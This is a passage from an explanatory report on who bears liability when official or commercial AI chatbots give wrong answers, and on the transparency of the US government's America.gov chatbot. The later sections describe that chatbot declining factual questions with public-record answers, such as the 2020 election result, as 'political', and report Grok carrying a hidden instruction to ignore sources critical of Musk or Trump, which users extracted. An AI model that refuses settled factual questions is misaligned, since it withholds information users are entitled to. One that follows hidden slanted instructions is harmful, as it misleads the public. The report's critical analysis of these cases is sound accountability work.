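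An official chatbot would be harder to defend on these grounds. The judges excused the developer partly because its users might ask about anything, whereas GOV.UK Chat covers only pages that the government wrote and selected. An institution that advertises its chatbot as a source of official information has also authorised it to speak, at least about the rules. A chatbot's spontaneous promise of money would still probably not bind a public authority, for much the same reason that a German official's promise must be made in the right form and by the right office.

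### Google and the publisher

Neither Moffatt nor Liang was the subject of the chatbot's answer. In Munich, the people who sued were.

In January 2026 somebody searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, a summary that Google's model writes above the search results, began with "yes". It included accusations that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, changed its name to avoid detection and charged for services nobody had ordered. The model had mixed up the publisher with other companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

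The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address, so they used its online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court, barred Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German courts have long treated search engines leniently, since a search engine only helps people find what others have written. An operator has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, and the judges refused it for several reasons:

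- The overview answered the question in its own words and its own structure, with advice on what to do.
- It made statements that none of the linked pages contained.
- Only Google could influence the model and its algorithms.
- Google could check the overview against its sources without contacting anyone, which it could not do for the truth of other people's websites.
- People can use the internet without AI summaries, whereas they could hardly use it without search.

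The judges also pointed out that the publisher could not have sued the linked websites, because those websites had never made the accusations. If Google were not responsible either, the publisher would have had no one to sue. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual.

Google announced in June that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company as saying that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Because these are interim proceedings, the case can go no further than Munich's higher regional court. Germany's Federal Court of Justice could rule on the question only in a full trial or another case.

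Lower courts have disagreed in the meantime. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) reports that on 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI summaries, reasoning that users understand them as digests of other people's websites. On 24 September a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had twice refused to correct the error. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode"; Pfitzer, 2026) quotes the judges as observing that Google would have found the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

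### Who was speaking, and what the claimants wanted

The four main cases look contradictory until one compares the claims.

| Case | Who complained | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt (Canada) | A customer who acted on the answer | Compensation | C$812.02 |
| Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick (Hamm) | A consumer association, for future patients | An order to stop | Order granted, plus €260 in costs |
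| Liang (Hangzhou) | A user who had already disproved the answer | The promised compensation | Nothing |
| The publisher (Munich) | A company that the answer described | An order to stop | Interim order, no damages |

The operators in Canada and Hamm were answering questions about their own business on their own websites, and neither could plausibly claim that the chatbot was a third party. A city or a tax office is in the same position. In contrast, the developer in Hangzhou was answering a question about a university it didn't run. Google was in between, since it drew on other people's pages but wrote the text itself.

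Only Moffatt got compensation for a loss. German courts can forbid a false statement even if no one was careless, so the Munich ruling does not mean that Google would owe damages for every mistaken overview. The question of damages may come up in Ontario, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*).

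An official chatbot could harm people in both ways. It could mislead the restaurant owner who asks about tips, or tell a customer that the owner's restaurant failed a hygiene inspection it had passed.

### Two houses with hidden defects

Two old cases about human experts show most clearly what changes when the operator is the state. In the United States, a couple named Neustadt bought a house for $24,000. The Federal Housing Administration had inspected it and valued it at $22,750, and the law required the seller to show buyers that valuation. Serious cracks soon appeared. A trial court found that the house had been worth only $16,000 and ordered the government to pay the $8,000 difference.

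American law starts from sovereign immunity, the rule that a government can be sued only where it has consented. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to claims for the negligence of federal employees, but it kept immunity for several types of claim, including any "arising out of" misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Neustadts argued that this meant only deliberate deception. The Supreme Court held that it also covers careless misstatements and overturned their award.

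In England, a couple named Harris bought a house for £9,000 with a mortgage from the local council. The council's valuer had inspected it but missed serious structural movement that made the house almost impossible to sell. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the council liable, and the couple received £12,000.

Two public valuers made similar mistakes about similar houses, and one family received £12,000 while the other received nothing. Charles Richmond, the former Navy welder who lost nearly $4,000 in benefits after wrong advice from personnel staff, also received nothing.

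#### The United States

An American who loses money because of a federal chatbot would face the same misrepresentation exception as the Neustadts. The user could argue that the agency's real fault was running bad software. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue over officials' poor supervision of the building of her house because that fault did not depend on anything they had told her. But a chatbot's answer normally does harm only because someone believes it, so a court would probably still treat the claim as misrepresentation. The same clause of the Act preserves immunity for libel and slander, which would block a claim like the Munich publisher's.

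Users who are physically hurt by wrong health information may have a better chance of compensation. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to apply the misrepresentation exception to a patient's claim that government doctors had not warned of the risks of surgery.

The Act does not cover cities, which follow their own state's law. In New York, a claimant must show that the city owed her a special duty beyond its duty to the general public. In *McLean v. City of New York* (2009), a mother chose a day-care provider from a list of registered providers, and her baby suffered a brain injury there. The city should not have renewed the provider's registration, but the state's highest court rejected the mother's claim because the city had given her no more than it gave everyone. A restaurant owner who used a public chatbot would struggle to show that the city had given her anything more.

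#### Britain and Canada

In Britain the Crown has been liable for its servants' negligence since 1947, and courts apply broadly the same principles to a public authority as to a private adviser. An authority is liable for a statement only if it took responsibility for its accuracy to the claimant, or people like them, for the kind of purpose they used it for. A council that values a house for its buyers has taken on that responsibility. In the 1990s the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a couple who had bought an unstable fishing boat that a government surveyor had wrongly certified as safe, because the certificate was meant to protect people at sea, not buyers' investments.

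Most people misled by GOV.UK Chat would also fail in a claim because they have lost nothing. The pensioner who must repay a heating payment was never entitled to it. The tribunal in Moffatt asked what position the customer would have been in without the false statement. By that test the pensioner is no worse off, because without the statement there would have been no payment.

The answer about giving a house to a sister, by contrast, could cause a real loss. Suppose a higher-rate taxpayer gives away a second home that has gained £100,000 in value, because the chatbot wrongly said that no tax would be due. At the current rate of 24%, after the £3,000 annual allowance, the giver owes £23,280 and has received no money from the gift to pay it. The bill counts as a loss if the giver can show that they would not have made the gift without the chatbot's answer. The government would argue that a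 free, general information tool creates no duty to protect people's finances, and that the giver ignored a warning. The giver would argue that the chatbot answered a specific question about a specific gift. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court could also find the government liable but reduce the damages because the giver did not check.

Canadian courts draw a similar line between individual answers and public statements. In 1969 British Columbia's Court of Appeal held a town liable after its licence inspector told a car dealer that a site was suitable for the business, although the zoning rules prohibited it. Business owners ask city chatbots very similar questions. But in *R. v. Imperial Tobacco* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that federal statements to the general public about low-tar cigarettes did not create a duty to individual smokers. A chatbot gives individual answers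 to the general public, so either case could apply.

The individual answer seems the better comparison, because a chatbot asks for the user's question and addresses its reply to that user. The objection is that an inspector advises a few dealers a week, while a chatbot could create thousands of duties of care a day. *Moffatt* would not settle the matter, because Rivers found the duty of care in a commercial relationship, and a tax office has no customers in that sense.

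#### Germany

Germany is the most favourable of these countries for the misled person, at least on paper. Under section 839 of the Civil Code and article 34 of the constitution, the state pays when someone carrying out a public office negligently breaches a duty owed to the person harmed. The courts have long held that information from an official must be correct, clear and complete, even when the official had no obligation to provide it.

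The claimant still has to prove fault, which the remedy for wrong advice in German social law does not require. No official wrote the chatbot's answer, so a claimant would have to argue that the authority organised its work negligently, for example by releasing a chatbot it knew was unreliable. The Austrian employment service launched its careers chatbot before fixing faults that its own specialists had reported, and a German claimant would want similar evidence. The state can also refuse to pay for mere negligence if the person can recover the money from someone else.

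### Compensation without a court

A lawsuit over a loss of a few hundred pounds or dollars costs more than it could recover. The realistic route is a complaint, first to the institution and then to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates unfair or incompetent administration.

In Britain the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can recommend that a department compensate a complainant for both financial loss and distress. Its scale for distress has six levels, from an apology with no money to £10,000 or more. The complainant does not have to prove a legal duty of care, because the ombudsman judges whether the department fell short of good administration. A department that knew its chatbot was giving a false answer and let it continue would find it hard to deny that it had.

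The ombudsman can recommend compensation but cannot order it. In March 2024 it found that the pensions department had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their pension age was rising, and recommended paying them between £1,000 and £2,950 each. The government refused in December 2024. The payments would have cost billions of pounds, which suggests that a department is least likely to pay when the same mistake has affected very many people. Chatbots tend to make the same mistake with many people.

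Australia has a compensation scheme that suits chatbot errors unusually well. Federal agencies may compensate people for "defective administration", which includes advice that was incorrect or ambiguous given all the circumstances. Claimants need not prove negligence, and there is no upper limit on payments. But payment is discretionary, so Joseph Pintarich, who borrowed money to pay the sum in a tax office letter that nobody at the office had read, could have asked for compensation but had no right to it.

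The cost of a compensation scheme for a chatbot is uncertain because nobody has measured how often wrong answers lead to losses. Suppose GOV.UK Chat took on enough call-centre work to give the estimated 4,400 inaccurate answers a day. If one in a thousand of these caused a loss of £1,000, full compensation would cost about £1.6 million a year. If one in fifty did, it would cost about £32 million. An institution could roughly estimate its own costs by recording complaints about chatbot answers separately, with the sums involved.

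### What a disclaimer can do

Official chatbots nearly always carry a warning, like New York's notice about legal and professional advice or Britain's request to double-check answers. These notices inform users of a risk and help the institution defend itself if someone sues.

English law used to give disclaimers great force. The modern law on careless statements began in 1963 with *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, in which an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after relying on a bank's reference for a client. The House of Lords held that an adviser could owe a duty of care for words alone, but the agency lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

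Parliament then limited the defense through the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Under the Act, which expressly covers government departments and local authorities, a notice that excludes liability for negligence causing financial loss works only if it is reasonable. Wyre Forest council's mortgage form told the Harrises that the valuation was for the council's use only and that the council accepted no responsibility for it. The judges refused to give this notice effect after considering whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyers could easily have paid for another opinion, how difficult the valuer's task was, and who could better bear the loss. Since 2015 a similar fairness test has applied to notices aimed at consumers.

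On these criteria, a chatbot's disclaimer would protect the institution better for some questions than for others. The institution's case is helped by the service being free, whereas the Harrises had paid for the valuation, and by the official page being one click away. But stating the minimum wage correctly is not difficult, the user has no bargaining power, and a government can bear a loss of £23,000 more easily than a family can.

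The recent chatbot cases divide along similar lines. The court in Hangzhou counted the developer's warnings in its favour. Rivers asked why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. In Hamm, the clinic argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, but it lost. In Munich, Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and that the overview contained no warning that it might be unreliable. They also said Google's feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

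That last remark contains the main objection to disclaimers on official chatbots. Institutions offer chatbots so that people don't have to read the pages, but the disclaimers tell them to do so anyway. Kevin Kim's department in New York promised "trusted information", but the city later told users not to trust it. Schneier and Sanders make the same complaint about companies that stand by their chatbots' statements only when it suits them.

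The objection is strong against a blanket notice, but not against every warning. A person who reads "This answer does not take your other income into account" learns what to check, and should fairly bear some of the loss if they ignore it. "AI can make mistakes" gives them nothing to act on, and because it is equally true of correct answers, a sensible user will either ignore it every time or stop using the chatbot. Courts could reasonably give effect to specific warnings and disregard general ones, which would give institutions a reason to write specific ones.

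### What the supplier owes

A public institution that pays a claim may want to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI, but the contract usually prevents this. Standard terms for business software cap the supplier's total liability, often at the fees from the previous twelve months, exclude indirect losses, and make the customer responsible for checking the accuracy of the output. Large AI companies do promise to cover the cost of some claims against their business customers, but these promises, called indemnities, mainly concern copyright. The supplier may therefore cover the claim if a novelist sues the city because its chatbot reproduced her work, but normally will not if a restaurant owner sues because the chatbot misstated the law on tips.

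The suppliers have a fair argument, because the institution controls most of what goes wrong in a particular answer. A model developer does not know New York's labor law better than New York does, does not choose the chatbot's source pages or write its instructions, and may earn less than a cent from an answer that costs someone thousands. Still, some faults belong to the supplier, such as an untested model update that makes a previously reliable chatbot leave out exceptions.

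Courts can refuse to enforce a contract's cap on a supplier's liability. In the late 1980s the computer company ICL supplied the English city of St Albans with software to run a new local tax. A mistake in the software overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low and lost over £1 million. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The High Court held that the cap was unreasonable, partly because ICL was insured for £50 million and the council had little choice of supplier. The Court of Appeal later reduced the damages but agreed that the cap was unreasonable.

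St Albans had lost its own money, though. In a chatbot case the user suffers the loss, and the institution has a loss to recover from the supplier only if it has to compensate the user. Where immunity protects the institution, as it usually does in the United States, it indirectly protects the supplier too. The misled user could try to sue the supplier directly, since federal immunity does not automatically extend to contractors, but would have to show that the supplier owed a duty to someone with whom it had no contract.

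Software companies often want customers to indemnify them, but American federal agencies may not promise money that Congress has not provided. Federal procurement rules make open-ended indemnity clauses unenforceable against the government.

#### The EU's new product rules

As written, the European Union's revised product liability rules take the approach the Hangzhou court rejected. They cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treat software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer cannot use a contract term to escape liability to the injured person.

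The directive will help very few people who get a wrong answer from an official chatbot. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as the tax bill for the sister's house, the fine or the missed benefit.

If a health chatbot gave the wrong dosage and made someone ill, the directive would cover that kind of damage, but the claim might still fail because the preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper who had followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the column should have said minutes. The court held that the newspaper was a product but the bad advice in it was a service. A chatbot's developer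 would argue that the software is like the newspaper and only the information was wrong. The injured person would reply that the software's whole function is to produce information, so software that produces dangerous answers is defective. The reply seems stronger, because people use a chatbot only for its answers, but the courts have yet to decide.

The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A person in the EU who loses money because of a misleading answer therefore still depends on national law on negligence and official liability.

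## Who controls what an official AI says, and who can check?

A person who claims compensation for a chatbot's answer has to explain why the chatbot gave it, but the institution holds the evidence. Its officials choose the chatbot's sources, instructions and model, and they can change any of these in an afternoon without telling anyone. Some answers about the president on America.gov, the US government's chatbot, changed within hours of the launch, and more than two months later nobody outside the government seems to know why.

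### Two days on America.gov

President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a government website with an AI chatbot, on 29 September 2026. Visitors can type a question, speak it in English, Spanish or French, or upload a letter from an agency, and the chatbot writes an answer with links. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and requires no account. For now the site only gives information, but the government plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals on it by early 2027. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump also signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

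The General Services Administration (GSA) and the National Design Studio share responsibility for America.gov. The GSA, which handles federal buildings, purchasing and shared technology, operates the site. The studio, a White House team, built it. FedScoop's *Trump targets federal web design in new executive order* describes the earlier order that created the studio, which concerned the look and usability of government websites. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, has said that the site's chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The site does not prominently name either model, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*. It promises that every answer "comes from official government websites" and that third parties never influence the accuracy of the answers. The second promise does not rule out influence by the government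 itself, which is not a third party.

Associated Press reporters tested the America.gov chatbot on its first day, and ABC News published the results in *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). The chatbot answered that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the 2020 election. Asked about Trump running in 2028, it cited the constitutional limit of two elections and said he had already won two. It attributed recent global warming, which Trump has called a hoax, largely to human emissions. Trump claimed at the launch to be the first president to forgo a salary, but the chatbot listed George Washington, Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy before him.

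While Trump was still speaking, the chatbot began replying that it could not answer "political questions." It gave this reply when the reporters asked again about the 2020 election, and when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The answers to all three questions are in public records. *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) reported the change that afternoon.

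The next day, the chatbot's answers varied with the user, the time and the wording of the question. At about 9:15 in the morning, Avery Lotz of the news site Axios asked who had won in 2020, and the chatbot said it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but gave a colleague in Arkansas the electoral votes, 306 for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump. In Florida, the response changed with the wording of the question. By the time Lotz's article, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026), appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the launch day. Throughout the day, according to The Straits Times, the chatbot continued to correct at least one of Trump's claims, that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, by citing the official price index.

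After the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked for comment, the White House said on launch day that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). In that statement, the White House neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had told the chatbot to stop saying Biden won the 2020 election. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report said the White House had made it stop, but the report itself, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert and two colleagues, 2026), shows only that the answers changed.

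By early December 2026, neither GSA nor the White House seems to have published the chatbot's instructions or an account of what happened. GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails. Ed Forst, who heads GSA, called America.gov his "moonshot" at a Google event on 20 October (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'*).

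### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that somebody changed the chatbot's system prompt or a filter. Three other explanations involve no decision about the president.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, told Axios that factual questions on charged subjects may be close to what a model treats as too political. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so a model can treat the same question as too political one time and not the next. Nesting also suggested that Gemini and Grok may treat such questions differently. America.gov says it may store some answers for up to two hours, so some users may have received copies of earlier replies.

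Each explanation predicts something different, so better evidence could separate them.

| Explanation | What repeated tests would show | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions or filters | Refusals jump at a particular time, on several subjects at once | Dated versions of the system prompt and filter settings |
| Chance | The same wording gets refusals at a steady rate all day | Many runs of one question on a single fixed version |
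| Two models | Refusals come mostly from one model, at a steady rate unless the share of questions sent to it changes | Logs showing which model wrote each answer |
| Cached answers | Word-for-word identical replies for up to two hours | Logs marking which replies were stored copies |

An outsider could have run the tests in the middle column, for example by asking the same question 30 times an hour, in a new session each time. If the refusal rate had risen from 10% to 50%, refusals would have gone from about 3 an hour to about 15, which is too large a jump to be chance. Nobody seems to have run such a test that day, and it is too late to run one now. The records in the right-hand column may still exist, but only the government and its suppliers have them.

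The reports are still evidence against some of the explanations. A cache cannot have started the refusals, because it only repeats answers the chatbot has already given. But it could have made a chance refusal look like a ban by repeating it to everyone who asked the same question over the next two hours. Chance alone does not explain the first day well, when the Associated Press got refusals on three subjects during one speech. If the chatbot had independently refused each question one time in five, it would have refused all three less than 1% of the time. The refusals may not have been independent, though, since all three questions are political in the same way. The use of two models could explain why colleagues in different states got different answers, but not why the refusals began when they did, unless the site had started sending more questions to the stricter model.

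A change to the instructions or filters during the launch is the most likely cause of the refusals, and chance and caching probably account for much of Wednesday's mixed responses. These are inferences from a few dozen questions. When Axios asked the chatbot, it replied that it could not share or reconstruct its internal instructions, and a model's description of its own settings is unreliable anyway.

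Even a dated system prompt would not show why a limit was added. An engineer who noticed the chatbot discussing elections might have added it on their own initiative or after a call from the president's staff. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that chance could explain the pattern, but also that the guardrails might be aligning the output with what the president or his party wants. Investigators would need emails and change requests to establish the motive. Anyone can run a cruder test of slant by asking the same question about both parties. If a chatbot explains Bill Clinton's impeachment but treats Trump's two as political commentary, its limit is not neutral.

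### What officials can adjust

Control over the sources has the most lasting effect, because the chatbot repeats whatever they contain. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its page on vaccines and autism to dispute that evidence supports the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. A chatbot limited to official pages will repeat the new text without any change to its software. Official sources also contradict each other. In January 2026 the White House published an account of the 2021 attack on the Capitol that repeats the president's claim of a stolen election, while court records from the rioters' prosecutions describe an attack on the vote count. Which account the user sees depends on how the system ranks its sources.

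The system prompt is the quickest part of an AI system to change. In February 2025 users got the commercial version of Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Three months later, after another change to the prompt, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Americans have therefore been able to read instructions given to the commercial version, but not the ones their government gives to the version on its own site.

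The choice of model matters because developers train in tendencies, including when to refuse, that no instruction fully overrides. The government gained some power over this through a new contract clause for buying AI, which GSA issued in the same week as the launch. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) sets out the terms. Suppliers must make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report any material change that makes the output more biased or less truthful. An earlier draft also banned suppliers from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", but the issued clause omits that language.

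These terms would protect the government from its suppliers, but they give the public no protection when the government changes the instructions itself, which it can do without notifying anyone. It is also unclear whether the clause applies to the contracts behind America.gov.

Filters and topic limits determine which questions the model can answer. America.gov limits political topics as well as tax, legal and investment advice, which can produce odd results. The site suggested that visitors ask "How can I invest in my child's future?" When Axios did, the chatbot said it could not give investment advice, then described some common methods, including the children's savings accounts that the government named after Trump. The site also invites people to give the details an adviser would ask for, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances".

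### Should an official chatbot refuse political questions?

There is a good case for refusing. The government belongs to people of every party, and a chatbot that argues about politics in the government's name could become a campaign tool for whoever holds office. The Hatch Act already forbids federal employees to use their official authority to influence an election. A chatbot's answers also vary from one user to the next, and inconsistent answers about an election would cause serious controversy. If an administration pushed for the chatbot to repeat the president's claims, a flat refusal would do less damage than a false answer.

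Most of the refused questions did not ask for commentary. The National Archives publishes the electoral votes for every presidential election, including Biden's 306 in 2020, and the site is supposed to provide official information. A chatbot that treats the result as "political commentary" implies that it is a matter of opinion. This subtly misinforms the user, and it matches the president's position.

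When an official chatbot refuses a question, people also go elsewhere for answers, which may be worse. States United, an American group that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to questions about elections in six states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses, and Google's AI in 55.6%. OpenAI planned to show live vote counts from the Associated Press in ChatGPT this fall, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, while the government's chatbot sometimes declined to say who had won an election six years earlier.

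The sensible complaint is about accountability. The government has a record, offers a service for finding government records, and withheld this one when it embarrassed the president. Legally, this still isn't censorship, because nobody stopped citizens from speaking or looking up the result, and the Supreme Court has long held that the government may choose its own messages. A First Amendment lawsuit to make the chatbot answer would almost certainly fail.

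A rule about records could meet both concerns. When an official record settles a question, the chatbot would answer it, quoting and linking to the record. It would decline questions that call for a judgement or a forecast, such as whether a president was any good, regardless of party. Where official sources conflict, as they do on the attack on the Capitol, it would attribute and date each account. The government would also have to publish a list of the subjects it had barred the chatbot from discussing. Officials could still distort the answers by rewriting the records, but that leaves traces that archivists and journalists can find.

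### The duty to say that it is an AI

Lawmakers have done most to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, which is also the easiest thing to check. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems that talk directly to people must design them so that people know this, unless it is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, its original date, although EU legislators postponed other parts of the Act. "Provider" includes a public authority that has a system built and offers it under its own name, so the rule should cover the Austrian employment service's careers chatbot.

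Article 50 also requires disclosure of deepfakes, and of AI-written text that an organisation publishes to inform people on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A court in the EU that had ChatGPT draft a news release could therefore leave out the label once a judge had approved it. The exception is sensible if the judge reads carefully, but the Arizona court's first release suggests that careful readers still miss things.

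Enforcement is weaker for public bodies than for companies. A company can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether and how far its own authorities can be fined.

California's SB 896, in force since January 2025, is narrower but in one respect more useful. When a state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits, it must tell them so and explain how to reach a human employee. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law covers only state agencies, so it doesn't apply to a city's chatbot or America.gov. There seems to be no general federal equivalent.

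Disclosing the use of AI helps most where people could mistake the machine for a person, as in a phone call or a letter. It would not have helped on America.gov, where users already knew they were talking to an AI but could not see what officials had told it to do. California's requirement to offer a human contact would at least give confused users someone to ask.

### Registers and published instructions

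Public registers are supposed to tell outsiders more. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body describes a tool, its purpose, the official responsible for it, the model and data behind it, the human oversight and the known risks. In 2024 the British government required its departments to complete records for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. The requirement is government policy, not a statute, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A parliamentary committee found 33 records in early 2025.

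GOV.UK Chat has a good entry in the register, and much of what outsiders know about the system comes from it. The Home Office's asylum tools went into use without an entry. This is roughly what to expect when a register depends on departments' own diligence, since the teams that are proud of their tool write the best entries.

A 2022 statute and White House guidance require American federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. These inventories can show that a chatbot exists and what it is for, but neither they nor the British register would have shown a change made on a Tuesday and perhaps reversed the next day.

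Only dated versions of the system prompt itself could show what an official AI was told to say and when, and no country seems to require their publication. Officials have two reasonable objections. People who know the instructions can write questions that get around them, and a supplier may regard part of the text as a trade secret. The first objection has some merit for passages that deal with attacks, which an agency could withhold. Neither objection justifies hiding a list of forbidden subjects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has stayed in business while publishing the system prompts of its own consumer apps for years.

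The Office of Personnel Management took a more open approach with FWD Chat, a trial chatbot released on 7 October 2026 that answers questions about the federal workforce. An OpenAI model translates each question into a database query, and the user can open a panel that shows the exact query behind the answer, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). Anyone who knows the query language can check whether the chatbot counted the right thing. The agency plans to connect FWD Chat to America.gov, and it would be better to keep the panel when it does.

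The panel doesn't show what the data leave out, so an answer can be incomplete even when the query is fully visible. Bernhard Kluger, an official at the agency under President Obama, complained that the chatbot could not tell him how many probationary employees lost their jobs in 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed them in large numbers.

#### Asking for the prompt

If an agency won't publish its AI's instructions, people can request them under the US Freedom of Information Act. The agency has 20 working days to respond, though many take far longer, and it can withhold only what fits one of nine exemptions. A request for America.gov's system prompt should go to GSA. The National Design Studio could argue that the Act doesn't cover it because it belongs to the president's own staff. Courts have held that the Act does not reach offices whose only job is to advise and assist the president.

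GSA might claim that the prompt contains a supplier's confidential business information, but that is hard to argue for text the government wrote. It might also claim that the prompt is part of its internal deliberations, but that exemption protects proposals and advice, and doesn't normally cover a rule the agency has adopted. An agency also can't withhold an internal rule simply because people might use it to get around the rule. The Supreme Court rejected most uses of that argument in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of stored explosives. An exemption for law enforcement techniques remains, but it doesn't seem to fit a chatbot that explains passport renewal. A determined requester would have a fair chance of getting the prompt, though perhaps a year late and after a lawsuit.

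### Keeping the logs

Requests work only if the records still exist. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information, in any format, that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business, and an agency may destroy it only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The standard schedule for public customer service records, which include enquiries and replies, lets agencies destroy them one year after the matter is resolved. A chatbot's conversations fit that description fairly well, though an agency could try to argue that they are too fleeting to count as records.

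Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives access to information an authority holds at the time of the request. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used it to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, along with the replies. This shows that conversations with an AI can be official information. But an authority that routinely deletes its logs after a few weeks can truthfully reply that it has nothing to disclose.

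Ordinary chat logs would not have solved the America.gov puzzle either, because they show the refusals without their cause. To reconstruct an answer, an investigator needs the time, the model and its version, the system prompt version, the passages that the search retrieved, any filter decision, and whether the reply came from the cache. None of this is personal data. Each entry would be a few lines long, because the log can refer to a stored copy of the prompt or page instead of repeating it.

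The questions are more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and their immigration status. A government that kept every conversation under the user's name would hold a rather frightening archive. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. An agency can reconcile privacy with accountability by removing personal details early and keeping the answers and the technical record for longer.

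Congress has begun to ask about these records, but in connection with the president's use of AI in military operations, not America.gov. In October 2026 the ranking members (senior minority-party members) of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on document retention and vendor contracts for AI, as FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) reports. Ranking members normally cannot issue subpoenas, so the administration can refuse.

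### Auditors

Unlike journalists, auditors with legal powers can inspect the records behind an official AI's answers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, has a statutory right to agencies' records. It gives requests from ranking members the same priority as those from committee chairs, so the minority party could ask it to examine America.gov without the majority's consent. GSA's own inspector general can also see the agency's records and publishes most of its reports. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once.

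Auditors have less power to get records from the White House than from agencies. If the president's staff ordered the change to the AI's answers, GSA's records might contain only the resulting instruction, and the Government Accountability Office has had little success in forcing the White House to disclose records. In 2002 a court dismissed the office's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force. In Britain, the National Audit Office can examine whether a department spent its money well, but by law it may not question the merits of policy objectives, and a minister would describe a ban on political answers as policy.

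Audits are also slow and rare. New York's auditors published their findings more than two years after the city launched its chatbot. A standing test would suit these systems better. An audit office could ask each official chatbot the same few hundred questions every day, including politically awkward ones about both parties, and publish the answers. The office would need no access to the agency's systems, and the test would have dated the change on America.gov to within a day, or an hour if it ran hourly. A university or newspaper could run the test too, although an agency would find it harder to ignore an official auditor.

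### Telling the people who got the wrong answer

None of these checks helps people who have already acted on a bad answer. No institution seems to have traced the users who got bad answers from its chatbot and told them about the error. Governments do trace people affected by their mistakes when they have the names. Since 2021, Britain's pensions department has searched its files for people it had underpaid, most of them women. It has found more than 100,000 and paid them hundreds of millions of pounds.

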